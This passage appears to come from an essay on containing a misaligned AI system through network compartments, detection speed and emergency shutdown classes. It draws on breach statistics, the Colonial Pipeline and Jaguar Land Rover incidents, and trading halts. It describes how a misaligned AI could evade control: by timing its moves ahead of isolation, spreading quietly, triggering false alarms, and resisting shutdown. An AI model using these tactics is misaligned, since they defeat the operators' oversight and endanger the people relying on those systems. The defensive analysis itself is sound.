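Detection times also vary, so a fast response can make the expected loss very small without bounding the damage. Suppose the response takes 72 hours on average and, until it comes, has the same chance of coming in each hour. If each crossing takes 15 hours, the intruder reaches about five compartments on average, as before, but about 4% of intrusions reach more than fifteen. Even if the response takes one hour on average and each crossing takes 5 hours, about one intrusion in 150 gets past the first boundary.

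Delaying an intruder bounds the damage only if operators cut it off on a fixed schedule, whether or not they have noticed it. For example, they could wipe and rebuild every compartment every four hours, if they knew that an intruder needed at least five hours to cross a boundary and couldn't resume where it left off after a rebuild. But if the misaligned AI system is part of what they reinstall, each rebuild puts it back.

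### Minutes to spread, weeks to notice

Human intruders already move much faster than most organizations respond. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from their first foothold to another machine, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Often no serious boundary stood between the machines, so these times are a lower limit on c for a well-divided network.

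Detection takes days or months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The median intruder was inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. Those workers are probably the closest human equivalent to a misaligned AI system, because their employers gave them access and there was no break-in to detect. At 15 hours per crossing, an intruder could cross 195 boundaries in 122 days.

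IBM's annual survey of 602 organizations that suffered data breaches gives even longer times. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the average at 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The gap may partly reflect method, since Mandiant's figure is a median, which a few very long cases barely affect, and the two companies study different incidents. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, against $4.32 million for shorter ones, a smaller difference than the race model would suggest. Many thieves presumably stop once they have the data they came for, but a system trying to keep spreading would not.

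Power grids can respond much faster. Relays can disconnect within seconds in planned islanding, and they did so at the French border during the Iberian blackout. They are this fast because they act on a simple electrical measurement, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AI agent's intentions.

### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI could shorten both the crossing time and the response time. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, the British agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's problems are mostly technical, and an attacking program can easily check whether it has succeeded, while defence has no such clear signal. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, but a mistaken defensive action affects a system that people are using. Martin (2026),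 in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows the defender down.

A reasonable reply is that much of defence happens before an attack. Defenders own the network, so they can let AI search a copy of it for flaws and test the repairs there. They can then judge success as clearly as an attacker can, because the attack either still works or doesn't. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, puts this kind of hardening first among the ways AI could help. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC is also planning Cyber Shield, a national system whose AI agents would find and counter weaknesses without necessarily needing people. According to Martin,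 as of September 2026 nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of patches.

There is some evidence that defensive AI already pays. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that AI and automation saved an average of $1.93 million per breach. IBM sells such tools, though, and the organizations that buy them may be better run in other ways. The Indian results, in IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026), are more informative because they separate detection from containment:

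| Use of AI and automation in security | Days to identify a breach | Days to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 236 | 75 |
| Extensive | 175 | 81 |

This is roughly what we would expect from Chismon's argument. AI helped organizations notice breaches but didn't help them act on live systems. However, figures from one country aren't conclusive, and a difference of six days may be due to chance.

Chismon seems right about networks where any defensive action can disrupt the whole organization. Small compartments weaken his argument, however, because they make mistakes cheaper. Isolation is worthwhile if

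p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss that isolation would prevent, and C the cost of isolating. Suppose L is £10 million. A company that can only shut down everything, at a cost of £5 million, should wait until it is more than 50% sure. If it can isolate one compartment for £100,000, anything above 1% is enough. Defenders with small compartments can therefore act on much weaker evidence, which usually means acting earlier, and they can more safely let software make the decision. Chismon's own framework points the same way, since it judges automated actions partly by how far they reach and whether someone can reverse them.

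### When isolation is the damage

A company that can't isolate part of its system may have to shut down all of it, as Colonial Pipeline did. The company carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in its office network. By 6:10 the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline because it couldn't tell whether the attackers had also reached the pump controls. Investigators found no evidence that they had.

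Colonial isolated its systems in little more than an hour, which was excellent, but the attackers had entered eight days earlier through an old remote access account that needed only a password. The pipeline stayed shut for five days, and thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the US government recovered. Its chief executive expected repairs to cost tens of millions, and the losses to everyone else are harder to estimate.

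Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), the British carmaker, suffered a much longer stoppage. After an attack in late August 2025, it first shut down all its systems worldwide (JLR, 2025). Production stopped for about five weeks, restarted in phases from 8 October and returned to normal in mid-November. BlastWave, a security company that sells tools for dividing networks, found no public evidence that the attackers had reached the factory controls. It also cites a New York Times investigation reporting that the attackers had been inside JLR's systems since at least June.

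The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) hack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025). More than 5,000 organizations lost money, mostly because they supplied JLR or sold its cars. MCAC's *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) notes that the centre expected a full recovery only in January 2026, so its estimate may be a little high. But cars took time to reach dealers after production recovered, and JLR (2026) reported that revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 39% lower than a year earlier.

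ISACA's *Balancing efficiency and resilience in digital supply chains* faults the design of JLR's systems, which meant the company had to either trust all of them or shut them all down. It puts JLR's own loss at around £50 million a week. At that rate, JLR would have saved about £200 million if separate factory systems had let production restart after one week instead of five, and its suppliers would have benefited too.

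That saving depends on where the boundaries run. A factory that loses its connection to the parts-ordering system soon has nothing to assemble, so a boundary between offices and factories wouldn't have been enough. Each compartment would have needed everything required to keep making one line of cars, including orders and deliveries. Colonial had a similar problem if, as CNN reported, it was also worried that it couldn't bill customers for fuel. If Colonial had been able to run billing separately and had a boundary it trusted around the pump controls, it might have avoided most of the five-day shutdown.

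Operators also need to know which compartments are clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that JLR's head of security at the time had more than 30,000 staff reset their passwords in person, even though the attackers hadn't compromised the system that manages logins. He wanted to be certain who was at the other end of every message. If each division had used separate logins, he might have had to check only some of the staff.

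Shutting down may still have been the right decision for both companies, because nobody knows how much further the attackers would have got if the systems had stayed on.

### Trading halts and the rush to sell first

Gruetzemacher cites stock exchanges' long experience with automatic isolation as a model for AI. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to check whether bad news is real and buyers time to arrive.

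But traders can see a halt coming. Someone who planned to sell during the afternoon may sell at once if a halt looks likely, which pushes prices closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and three co-authors, 2024) models investors who hold shares with borrowed money. They can't adjust their positions once trading stops, so they cut them beforehand. In the model, prices become more volatile near the limit, and the market is more likely to hit it than it would be without the halt rule.

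For example, in January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute pause in stock trading after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. On the first trading day, the market paused, reopened and hit the 7% limit within minutes. Three days later it closed after about 15 minutes of trading in total, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening. Chinese shares had other reasons to fall that week, so the halts don't account for the whole decline.

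The US experience was better. Trading stopped four times in March 2020, and the index never reached the 13% limit. A working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The wider gap between the first two limits may have helped, since it was six percentage points in the US and two in China.

A misaligned AI system could have the same incentive as those investors. If it can see that operators are about to isolate it, it loses little by acting immediately, even if it would otherwise have waited. Operators could keep their thresholds secret, but that would make it harder to agree in advance on who may cut off what. Going straight from normal operation to full isolation gives the system less warning than a gradual response, but causes more disruption when the alarm is false.

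### Emergency separation after losing control of an AI system

Gruetzemacher's proposal is gradual. It has three classes of measures, with different versions for adversarial systems and for accidents:

| Class | Against an adversarial system | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
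| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting infrastructure links between them |

Class 0 is limited to a single data centre. For adversarial systems, each higher step needs approval from a higher level of government and stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The measures against accidents are more like circuit breakers: they trip automatically and are easy to reset.

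The measures themselves do far more harm as they escalate. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital networks for days could cause severe shortages, and that a Class 2 shutdown would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He therefore considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. The alternative is to verify with very high confidence and then seek a decision at the highest political level, which takes time. His framework leaves out detection and verification, a limitation he acknowledges, and these are likely to be the slowest steps in the race model.

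He suggests that a government should move up to the next class of measures once the damage is about as large as the harm those measures would cause. This keeps the response proportionate, but a better guide is the harm the measures could still prevent, multiplied by the probability that the threat is real. Suppose dividing a country's networks for a week would cost $50 billion, and the damage from an incident doubles every day. If the government waits until the damage reaches $50 billion and then takes a day to act, the damage will have reached $100 billion. A system that has spent a month quietly gaining access may have caused no damage on the day when isolating it would do the most good.

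Gruetzemacher also recommends food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power, which would make this decision easier. They would make a shutdown less harmful, so leaders could order one on weaker evidence. He argues that this would also deter an AI system that was assessing its chances, because it would have more reason to expect people to go through with a shutdown. Such deterrence requires a system that aims to avoid being shut down and can judge how likely that is. These measures would be useful in a flood or a war anyway.

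### An adversary that waits or raises false alarms

Defenders often notice an intruder only when it does something harmful, so a patient one can largely choose when it is detected. If it starts in one of ten compartments and each crossing takes 15 hours, it can reach them all in 135 hours, less than six days. If it causes no visible harm before then, isolating the compartments within an hour of the first damage is too late. In BlastWave's summary of the New York Times account, the JLR attack followed the same pattern. The company received a warning in June and rebuilt a vulnerable server, but the attackers had already moved beyond it and struck at the end of August.

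The delay that boundaries create is therefore useful only if crossing them sets off an alarm. Boundaries are good places for detectors because little traffic should pass through them, and most of it should be routine. A misaligned AI system may still go unnoticed if its legitimate work takes it across them.

The opposite tactic is to provoke unnecessary shutdowns. Colonial shut down its pipeline after an attack because it could not rule out that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, although it had no evidence that they had. An adversary can create this doubt deliberately. If a shutdown costs £5 million and a real intrusion costs £10 million, two false alarms cost as much as one successful attack. After a few false alarms, the operators may ignore the next one or switch off the automatic response, which gives a real attack more time.

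Making isolation less disruptive helps against both the adversary that raises false alarms and the one that waits. Adjusting the threshold can't do this, because lowering it helps the first and raising it helps the second. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after they lost contact with the grid operators, so cutting such a farm's data links as a precaution would cause little disruption, and an adversary would gain little by tricking someone into doing it.

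Designers can also limit what each alarm can disconnect. If an alarm can isolate only its own compartment, a misaligned AI system there can shut down only what it could already damage by triggering it. An alarm that can shut down the whole company gives the system a channel to every other compartment, and premise 2 requires designers to know about such channels. Under the narrower rule, however, neighbouring compartments stay connected to each other until their own detectors react, even if the AI system has already reached them.
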